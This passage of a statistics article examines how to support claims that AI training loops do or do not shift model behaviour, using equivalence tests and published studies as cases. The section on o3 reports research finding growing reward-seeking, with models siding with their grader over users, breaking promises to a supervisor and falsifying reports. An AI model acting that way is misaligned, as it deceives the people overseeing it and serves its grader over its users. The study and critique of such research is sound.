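Developers often need to conclude the opposite, that a loop does not change a behaviour and is safe to continue. The usual evidence is a non-significant trend test, but such tests often miss real trends. If sycophancy rises by 2 points per round, three runs of the invented loop fail to show a significant trend 63% of the time. Noisier data make the claim easier to defend, as with the argument that no dip was significant.

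*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them had inferred this from a non-significant result. This mistake is more dangerous in safety work, where missing a real drift could expose users to a harmful model. An ordinary 5% test limits how often researchers report a drift that did not happen, but not how often they miss a real one.

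### Equivalence testing

No experiment can show that a slope is exactly zero, but it can show that the slope is too small to matter. The standard method uses two one-sided tests:

1. Before training, choose the margin Δ, the largest drift per round that would not matter.
2. Run the loop n times, fit a slope to each run, and calculate the average slope b̄ and the standard deviation s.
3. Test the null hypothesis that the true slope is Δ or higher, at the one-sided 5% level.
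4. Test the null hypothesis that the true slope is −Δ or lower, at the same level.
5. Claim stability only if both tests reject their null hypotheses.

As *Optimal testing of equivalence hypotheses* sets out, both tests reject when

|b̄| < Δ − t × s/√n,

where t is the 95th percentile of the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the slope to lie between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. The two tests need no correction, as *Multiple testing* (2026) notes, because at most one of the null hypotheses can be true.

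The null hypothesis is now that the loop drifts, so noise makes stability harder to claim instead of easier. A drift can also be statistically significant but negligible in size. If 40 runs have an average slope of 0.4 points per round and a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% interval is 0.02 to 0.78, so the loop drifts, but by less than 1 point per round.

Some AI researchers already use this test. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares two kinds of probe, small models that read information from a language model's internal activity. It averages the difference between them over seeds, treats each of ten language models as one observation, and requires the 90% interval to lie within ±0.03.

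### How many runs a stability claim takes

The table applies the test to the four-round design from the budget section, in which slopes have a standard deviation of 1.2. The margin is 1 point per round.

| Runs | Half-width of the 90% interval | Average slopes that pass | Chance of passing if there is no drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.14 | None | 16% |
| 6 | 0.99 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 23% |
| 8 | 0.80 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 40% |
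| 10 | 0.70 | −0.30 to 0.30 | 57% |
| 14 | 0.57 | −0.43 to 0.43 | 81% |

The middle columns assume the observed standard deviation is exactly 1.2. Under that assumption, five runs fail even if their average slope is zero. In the last column the observed value can vary, so five runs occasionally pass when their slopes happen to lie close together.

Detecting a true slope of 1 point per round takes about 14 runs. Five runs were nearly enough in the earlier section only because the rise there was twice as large. If a fall in sycophancy would be harmless, the researcher can drop the lower test, and 11 runs are then enough for 80% power.

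A researcher with only five runs can still report which drifts the data exclude. If the average slope is 0.3, the 90% interval runs from −0.84 to 1.44, which rules out a rise of more than about 1.4 points per round. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports its results this way. In that study, a language model revised research proposals for six rounds using a judge's feedback, without any training. When judges from another model family scored the proposals, this feedback beat generic revision by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the data excluded an advantage of 0.26 or more. Zhang and Yang call such figures exclusion bounds, not proof of equivalence, because they calculated them from the data instead of choosing a margin beforehand.

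The ordinary equivalence test needs a margin chosen in advance, but *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops methods for margins chosen after seeing the data. These methods use e-values, which measure evidence in much the same way as the growing stake in the always-valid tests described earlier.

A score can also stay flat because the evaluation is insensitive. The earlier hypothetical judge with 20% sensitivity would register a rise of 2 points per round as 0.4 points, which could pass the test. The researcher should therefore score a model deliberately trained to be more sycophantic and check that the measured rise is about the right size.

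### When no run goes wrong

Some stability claims are about how often a loop goes wrong and not about its average slope. If none of n independent runs goes wrong, the upper 95% limit on the true rate p is the value at which such luck would have a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten runs, the limit is 26%. Roe and colleagues repeated a case of superstitious optimism ten times from the same seeded model, and it never amplified again. A loop that amplifies one time in four would still produce that result about 6% of the time. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give this formula for small medical trials and warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because no patient had a bad reaction.

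The formula also gives the number of runs to plan. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% takes 29 runs without a failure, ruling out 5% takes 59, and 1% takes 299. For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the simpler approximation 3/n. It also advises asking how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for harm. If the evaluation recognises only 80% of the runs that amplify, the upper limit after ten clean runs rises from 26% to 32%.

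### Is iterative fine-tuning mostly idempotent?

The data in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe et al.) give much stronger support to the claim that amplification is rare than to the claim that scores barely change. The title could mean either, because an operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

In the document experiments, 258 of 270 trials did not meet the rule for amplification, and the earlier Wilson interval put the true amplification rate below about 8% for settings like these. But the trait faded in many of those 258 trials, so they were not stable. Roe and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion, describing most loops as either idempotent or dissipative.

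Their rule also allows substantial upward drift. A score that rises by 2.4 points in each of six rounds gains 14.4 points and does not count as amplification, because the threshold is 15. That threshold helps avoid false alarms, but it is a generous margin for stability. Some loops also had little room to rise. Roe and colleagues deliberately included seeded models that scored above 80, and a model that starts above 85 cannot gain 15 points on a scale that ends at 100.

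Having only 12 evaluation questions per trait adds further uncertainty. Suppose the change in score between the seeded model and a later round varies across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average change then has a standard error of 20/√12, or 5.8 points, and a 90% interval of about ±10 points. Even if the measured score did not move, the true change over a wider set of similar questions could be nearly 10 points. More runs with the same questions do little to reduce this uncertainty.

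The questions that test for pessimism about Nvidia do not mention the company. They ask about topics such as houseplants and road trips, and the judge also gives credit for general caution. A flat score on these questions shows little about what the model would tell an investor.

Roe and colleagues say that with more computing power they would have used more questions and a stronger judge. Their evaluation could detect large rises, since it did so in continual preference training, the exception that "mostly" allows for. The data therefore support the claim that rises of 15 points or more were rare in small document-training loops. Showing that traits stayed constant would require an equivalence test on the net changes, with a margin well below 15 points and many more questions.

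### Margins for drift that adds up

Even a drift of 1 percentage point per round would raise a sycophancy rate from 20% to 40% over 20 rounds. The margin should therefore be based on the total change that is acceptable over the planned number of rounds. If that is 5 points over 20 rounds, the margin is 0.25 points per round.

*A statistical test to show negligible trend* (2005) applies a similar approach to animal populations. It proposes treating a trend as negligible if the population would take at least 20 years to halve or double, which is a slope within ±0.0346 (about ln 2/20) per year on a logarithmic scale. Only one of the four amphibian populations it analyses provides significant evidence of a negligible trend.

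Lakens suggests that psychologists without a practical or theoretical reason for choosing a margin should use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. This is a poor rule for safety claims because it gives weaker experiments wider margins. With five runs of the invented loop, the margin would be about 1.9 points per round, almost as large as the rise that earlier sections treated as a real problem.

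A margin based on consequences can require a lot of training. The researcher would need about 200 runs of four rounds to have an 80% chance of showing that a loop without drift stays within 0.25 points per round. About 34 runs of 20 rounds would achieve the same precision with less total training (680 rounds instead of 800) and would cover the whole period of interest.

Comparing each round only with the previous one can miss such a build-up, as the introduction's example of ten program replacements showed. Medical statisticians call the equivalent problem bio-creep, in which each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last until one is much worse than the original. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends comparing every new drug with the same high-quality treatment. *A victim of its own progress* recommends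 basing margins partly on the original drug's placebo-controlled trials. In a training loop, the equivalent of a fixed treatment is round 0, so every round should be compared with it.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson, in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of drug trials and found that bio-creep was rare unless the comparison drug's effect changed from one trial to the next. This offers only limited reassurance about training loops, because a loop applies the same recipe every round and may keep shifting behaviour in the same direction, whereas each new drug is developed separately and may be better or worse than the last. Zhang and Yang note that their bounds do not rule out slow accumulation over repeated generations. Their data cannot exclude an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations, which would grow to a full standard deviation after five repetitions if each added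 the same amount.

### Beyond the observed rounds

Even a narrow interval around zero applies only to the rounds that the researcher scored. Drug companies face the same limit when they set expiry dates. ICH's *Evaluation for Stability Data* (2003), a guideline from an international body that harmonises drug regulation, notes that data can reveal that a trend fits poorly within the observed period but not beyond it. When a drug shows little change, the guideline allows a shelf life of up to twice the observed period, but no more than 12 months beyond it. Further measurements must confirm the extension. ICH merged this guideline with related ones in November 2026, according to GMP-Verlag.

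Extrapolating to twice the observed period would be harder to justify for a training loop than for a drug. Chemists can often assume that a drug degrades at a constant rate, and they also test it under harsher storage conditions. Researchers rarely know the shape of a behavioural trend in advance. In one form of continual preference training that Roe and colleagues tested, models from the early rounds scored very close to the initial model, but the trait later grew stronger.

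Delayed change also occurs without training. *ContextEcho* (2026) measures how a model's persona drifts during long coding sessions and counts a gap of 0.30 as drift. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was 0.04 at steps 1 and 5 but 0.68 by step 25. Someone who stopped at step 5 would have seen no sign of drift. Claude Opus 4.1 showed no drift at any measured point in 1,500 steps, so early stability sometimes lasts.

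Longer runs provide the most direct evidence. Roe and colleagues trained one small model on its own answers for 20 rounds, and its level of mystical bliss persisted but did not increase when the seed dataset was large enough. They infer that, at worst, a new generation can reliably show a trait only as strongly as the previous one did. That is a broad conclusion to draw from small datasets, and they leave open whether their findings hold at the scale of frontier training.

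Without longer runs, extrapolation needs a reason to expect that changes will stop accumulating. One of the pulls described earlier, such as fresh human data in every round, is a plausible reason. A flat average slope is not enough, even if it stays flat. If the invented loop has no average drift but its random steps of 2 points all persist, the true level after 20 rounds will have a standard deviation of 8.9 points, and more than half of runs will end over 5 points from where they started. A developer who continues training a single model should therefore keep scoring it against round 0 and decide in advance at what level to stop the loop.

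## Published trend claims examined

### Reward-seeking during one o3 training run

In reinforcement learning, a grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. In July 2026, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that OpenAI's o3 sided with its grader more often as training went on. They studied four checkpoints from a single training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The checkpoints are the equivalent of rounds in a training loop.

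A model that follows its grader's preferences usually behaves like one that follows its users', because the two seldom conflict. The researchers therefore created conflicts:

1. They generated thousands of documents about a fictional world in which two authorities had opposite preferences. In one version, the grader rewarded list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users preferred ordinary loops.
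2. They fine-tuned one copy of the checkpoint on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and recorded the share of answers with comprehensions.
4. They subtracted the second copy's share from the first's, with both in log-odds. A positive gap means that the model leans towards the grader.

If the two shares were 80% and 40%, the gap would be 1.8.

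The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law should matter little to a coding model. At each checkpoint, the researchers fine-tuned 36 models, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features of coding style and two directions, and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. The table gives the posterior probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first.

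| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python Tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Broken Promises Coding | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Ethical-Dilemma Coding | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Agentic Coding | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the other ten evaluations, all 30 probabilities were above 0.5 and 20 were above 0.95. The evidence is weak for Agentic Coding, which consists of ordinary programming exercises. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that models may recall the fictional preferences less often in some settings.

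The probability of 1.000 accounts only for noise from sampling answers. The researchers drew 20,000 sets of rates that were plausible given the observed answers, and counted how often the later gap was larger. The fine-tuned models, the evaluations and the training run were the same in every draw. Each average gap comes from about 25,200 answers from only six fine-tuned models, so even a small change can get a high probability. The pairing of users with EU law, meant as a control, reached 0.980.

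Each setting had only one fine-tuned model, so chance differences between models could also change the gap. In the five repeats of one setting mentioned earlier, which used a smaller model, the share of comprehensions ranged from 82% to 86%. With 200 to 245 answers per model, evaluation noise alone would typically produce a range of about 6 points. The repeats therefore show no sign of extra variation, although their heavily overlapping training documents could have hidden some. The average gap rose in all three pairings with the grader, which is also reassuring because each pairing used its own fine-tuned models.

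### Other explanations for the o3 result

The researchers examined eight other explanations. The rise persisted when they compared answers with similar amounts of reasoning, included garbled answers, or measured the gap in percentage points instead of log-odds. The documents about different authorities were also similarly believable to both early and late checkpoints.

Better recall is harder to rule out. The late checkpoint mentioned the fictional preferences in its reasoning more often than the early one. If a model already favoured its grader, better recall alone would widen the gap. The pairings without the grader are a weak control because the models hardly ever mentioned the other authorities in the four evaluations where the researchers measured such mentions.

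To check whether recall explained the rise, the researchers repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The probability of a rise was still at least 0.997 for each grader pairing. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers in each of the ten added evaluations, and only seven or eight of the 14 evaluations had enough data to contribute. The few early answers that passed may be unusual. The researchers reasonably conclude that recall explains only part of the rise.

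A second experiment found a much larger effect. The models had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool they needed to finish the task. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% after training on documents in which it rewarded honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Even if each of the four fine-tuned models had a chance standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of this growth would be only 10 points. The late checkpoint also showed the larger difference in a second task, about falsifying reports, but that test reused these fine-tuned models.

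Together, the experiments are good evidence of a net change in this run, at least on short coding tasks. The evidence for an ordered trend is weaker, because the posterior probabilities compare only the first and last checkpoints. Four gaps in perfect order would occur with probability 1/8 under the random-walk null.

The study provides much less evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The researchers acknowledge that they studied a single run and that other setups could differ. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where cheating earned reward. On one evaluation, the average preference for the grader's choice rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. These results make a general effect more plausible, but they don't replicate the o3 recipe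 because both models had learned to cheat.

Repeating the o3 run would be extremely expensive, but repeating the fine-tuning would not. The researchers could fine-tune several models per setting, each on newly written documents, and treat each model as one observation. To support a claim about reinforcement learning, they could train a small open model several times with real rewards and several times with random ones. They also propose testing cases where the grader conflicts with Python's official style guide, to check that the late checkpoint is not just more responsive to anything related to code.

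### The original self-rewarding loop

Papers on self-improvement often report a gain after every round. An influential early example is *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which started from Llama 2 70B. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them on a five-point scale. DPO then trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one.

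Yuan and colleagues measured the progress of their self-rewarding loop with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate was 9.9% for the model they call iteration 1, 15.4% for iteration 2 and 20.4% for iteration 3. But iteration 1 had only ordinary supervised training, so it is round 0 of the loop, which ran for two rounds.

Both gains are larger than evaluation noise would explain, at about 4.6 and 3.7 standard errors by the earlier rule of thumb for models that answer the same prompts. In direct comparisons on 256 other prompts, the round-1 model also beat its predecessor on 55.5% and lost on 11.7%, while the round-2 model won on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. These results support the strictest claim, an increase at every round, for the models this run produced.

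The results in "Self-Rewarding Language Models" don't show that self-rewarding caused the gains in both rounds. The second round trained on 6,942 pairs of answers and the first on 3,964, so some of the second gain may come from the extra data. Yuan and colleagues also saved a checkpoint every 200 training steps and had Claude 2 compare its answers with the previous checkpoint's to decide when to stop. They used separate validation prompts, so this did not bias the test scores directly, but it gave the loop a source of improvement besides self-rewarding.

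Selection alone can improve a model. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports tuning a rival method's settings to maximise its win rate at each iteration. Suppose four settings have no average effect on the win rate, but chance makes the resulting models' true win rates vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the researcher identifies the best of the four models and continues from it, the win rate will rise by about 2.1 points per round, as fast as sycophancy rises in the invented loop. A placebo loop with randomly chosen winners and the same selection of checkpoints or settings would show how much of a rise comes from selection.

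### Do the gains continue?

Researchers later ran similar loops for longer and adjusted the win rates for answer length, because judges tend to favour long answers. The table shows the adjusted rates. The first two rows come from *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which adds a step in which the model also judges its own judgements. The last two show loops in which the model judges its own answers, which *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used for comparison.

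| Loop | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, Llama 3 8B | 22.9% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-rewarding, Llama 3 8B | 22.9% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Self-judging, Llama 3 8B after DPO | – | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% | – |
| Self-judging, Zephyr 7B | – | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% | – |

The ordinary self-rewarding loop gained 3.5 and 4.5 points in rounds 2 and 3 but only 0.6 in round 4, which is about 0.4 standard errors. Meta-rewarding kept improving, and its smallest gain, 2.8 points in round 3, is about 1.67 standard errors by the same rule of thumb. That is just above the one-sided threshold of 1.645, so the results narrowly support an increase at every round in this run. Longer answers are unlikely to explain the gains, since the average length stayed between 1,949 and 2,064.

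Length may matter more in the Zephyr loop. Its unadjusted win rate was almost the same in rounds 1 and 2 (17.8% and 17.9%), while the adjusted rate fell by 1.2 points. Longer answers may be hiding a small loss of quality, although the fall is only about one standard error. The Llama loop's fall of 4.9 points in round 3 is much clearer, at about 3.5 standard errors. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* reports a similar fall for its own method and suggests that reusing prompts every round may be the cause.

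Another reason to expect such loops to level off is that the model's best and worst answers become more alike as it improves, which leaves less to learn from each pair. Fu and colleagues' theory also predicts convergence. They proved that the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, which resembles the pull towards a fixed point described earlier more than a constant drift. But their reward is the model's own log-probability, so the theorem describes growing confidence and consistency, not necessarily better answers.

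Reporting only the best round can hide this levelling off. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports AlpacaEval win rates of 29.4% for its method's best iteration and 19.7% for the best iteration of ordinary self-rewarding. This gap of nearly 10 points is too large to come from picking the luckiest of a few rounds. It supports the claim that the new method is better, but not that scores rise steadily. On the other two benchmarks, the new method scored highest at iteration 1 on one and iteration 0 on the other, so further training did not improve its best score on either.

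*DRIFT*, the method that learns from dissatisfied users, has a similar problem. The paper describes "steady improvements" over two rounds. Its main table has 16 scores for each round, covering two model sizes, two amounts of data and four measures. Between rounds 1 and 2, eight scores rose, seven fell and one stayed the same. A claim of net improvement is easier to defend, because 15 of the 16 scores were higher after round 2 than in the original model. Some of that gain may come from a short training stage before the loop, however. The clearest trend is a decline in SPIN, a rival method that uses fixed answers from real conversations as its preferred examples, with all eight of its scores falling in both rounds.

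None of the round-by-round results above includes the spread over repeated runs, so the AlpacaEval calculations apply only to the models from those particular runs. Even for those models, the calculations are rough, because the rule of thumb comes from tests with right and wrong answers. Repeating a small loop five times would help estimate that spread, with a separate sampling seed for every request to avoid the problem that Liu and Han found.

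### A self-training loop with three seeds

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about a training recipe. The loop gives a model only broad topics, such as abstract algebra. The model writes questions, worked solutions and answers, and two filters remove questions that seem flawed or too easy. A "teacher" version of the model receives each solution, and a "student" version learns to match the teacher's predictions without the solution. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

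The main benchmark was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It was scored from the probabilities the model assigned to each option, so longer answers could not raise the score.

| Rounds completed | 0 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 37.5% | 43.1% | 47.7% | 46.2% | 46.2% |

The score of 47.7% is an average over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Treating each run as one observation gives a net rise of 10.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.2 to 12.2. This is strong evidence that the recipe produces a net change, though the estimate may be slightly optimistic because the seven rounds and several other settings that Sick and colleagues chose also gave the highest MMLU scores.

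The five scores are poor evidence of a continuing rise. The net change is beyond reasonable doubt, but the scores stop rising after round 7, so their exact one-sided Mann-Kendall p-value is 0.17. It is also unclear whether performance then declined. If the later scores come from single runs, the fall of 1.5 points is only about 1.6 standard errors. Measuring all the seeds after every round would show whether the loop peaks or levels off.

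The study also included a placebo condition, in which the teacher saw a solution to a different question on the same topic. The score still rose by 2.7 points, so about three-quarters of the gain depended on matching solutions to questions. The rest could come from other parts of the loop, such as averaging the weights.

### Scores across model releases

A developer may change almost anything between successive releases of a commercial or open model, even though the releases can look like rounds of a loop. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive releases from each of four open model families: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They used 200 fixed questions from each of five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety, and averaged the scores over three prompt templates.

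Fan and colleagues claim that a score for one release should not be assumed to hold for the next. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 points between neighbouring releases, compared with 2.2 points in simulations where each family kept the same underlying score and the answers were independent. The researchers present the ratio of these changes, 3.6, as a measure of size and deliberately do not convert it into a p-value. Every release answered the same questions, and the three prompt templates gave related results, so the simulations could overstate or understate the noise. The researchers had stored only total scores, so they could not compare releases question by question.

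The scores show no common direction. Each of the 20 series has three scores, giving 40 changes between neighbouring releases, of which 19 were falls. Five series rose at both steps and four fell at both. These nine consistent series are not evidence of a trend, because we would expect about 6.7 if all orders were equally likely and 10 if the scores followed a random walk.

A reader can test for an overall improvement by reducing each family to one number, as with runs of a loop. From the first release to the third, the average score over the five benchmarks rose by 14.5 points for Yi, 2.4 for Mistral and 8.0 for Gemma, and fell by 6.3 for Qwen. The mean rise is 4.7 points, with a standard error of 4.4 and a p-value of 0.37. Four families are too few to rule out a sizeable trend in either direction.

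Even a significant rise would be hard to interpret. Yi's second and third releases came out in the same month and have 6 and 9 billion parameters. Gemma grew from 7 to 12 billion over its three releases. Fan and colleagues found a similar average change, 7.7 points, when they used only pairs of equal size, but training data and methods still differed within those pairs.

The scoring method could also have affected the results. Fan and colleagues limited answers to 64 tokens, and one of their three templates encouraged step-by-step reasoning and took the last option letter as the answer. A release that reasons for longer might reach the limit before giving its final choice. This could explain part of some large falls, such as Qwen's drop from 51.3% to 24.7% on the truthfulness benchmark. Rerunning the test with a higher limit would show whether it does, and saving the result for every question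 would allow paired comparisons.

The audit therefore supports its modest recommendation to test each new release again. Mitic and colleagues' test of version order, discussed earlier, was better suited to finding a shared direction of change, but it also compared releases that were not made by repeating one procedure.

### The claims compared

The table lists the strongest claim that each study's results support. "Runs" means the number of training runs behind each reported score.

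| Study | Published claim | Rounds | Runs | Main controls | Strongest supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* | o3 increasingly sided with its grader | 4 checkpoints | 1 | Pairs without the grader, checks of other explanations | Net change in this run on short coding tasks |
| Yuan and colleagues | Answers improve with each iteration | 2 | 1 | Model with supervised training only | Increase at both rounds in this run |
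| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Training brings significant improvement | 4 | 1 | Length adjustment, ordinary self-rewarding loop | Increase at every round in this run, narrowly |
| *DRIFT* | Steady improvements | 2 | 1 | Two rival loops | Net improvement on most measures |
| Sick and colleagues | Repeated self-training improves the model | Up to 20 | 3 for the main result | Solutions to the wrong questions | Net change for the recipe in small models |
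| Fan and colleagues | Scores do not carry over between releases | 3 releases | 1 per release | Simulations without drift | Scores changed, with no shared direction |
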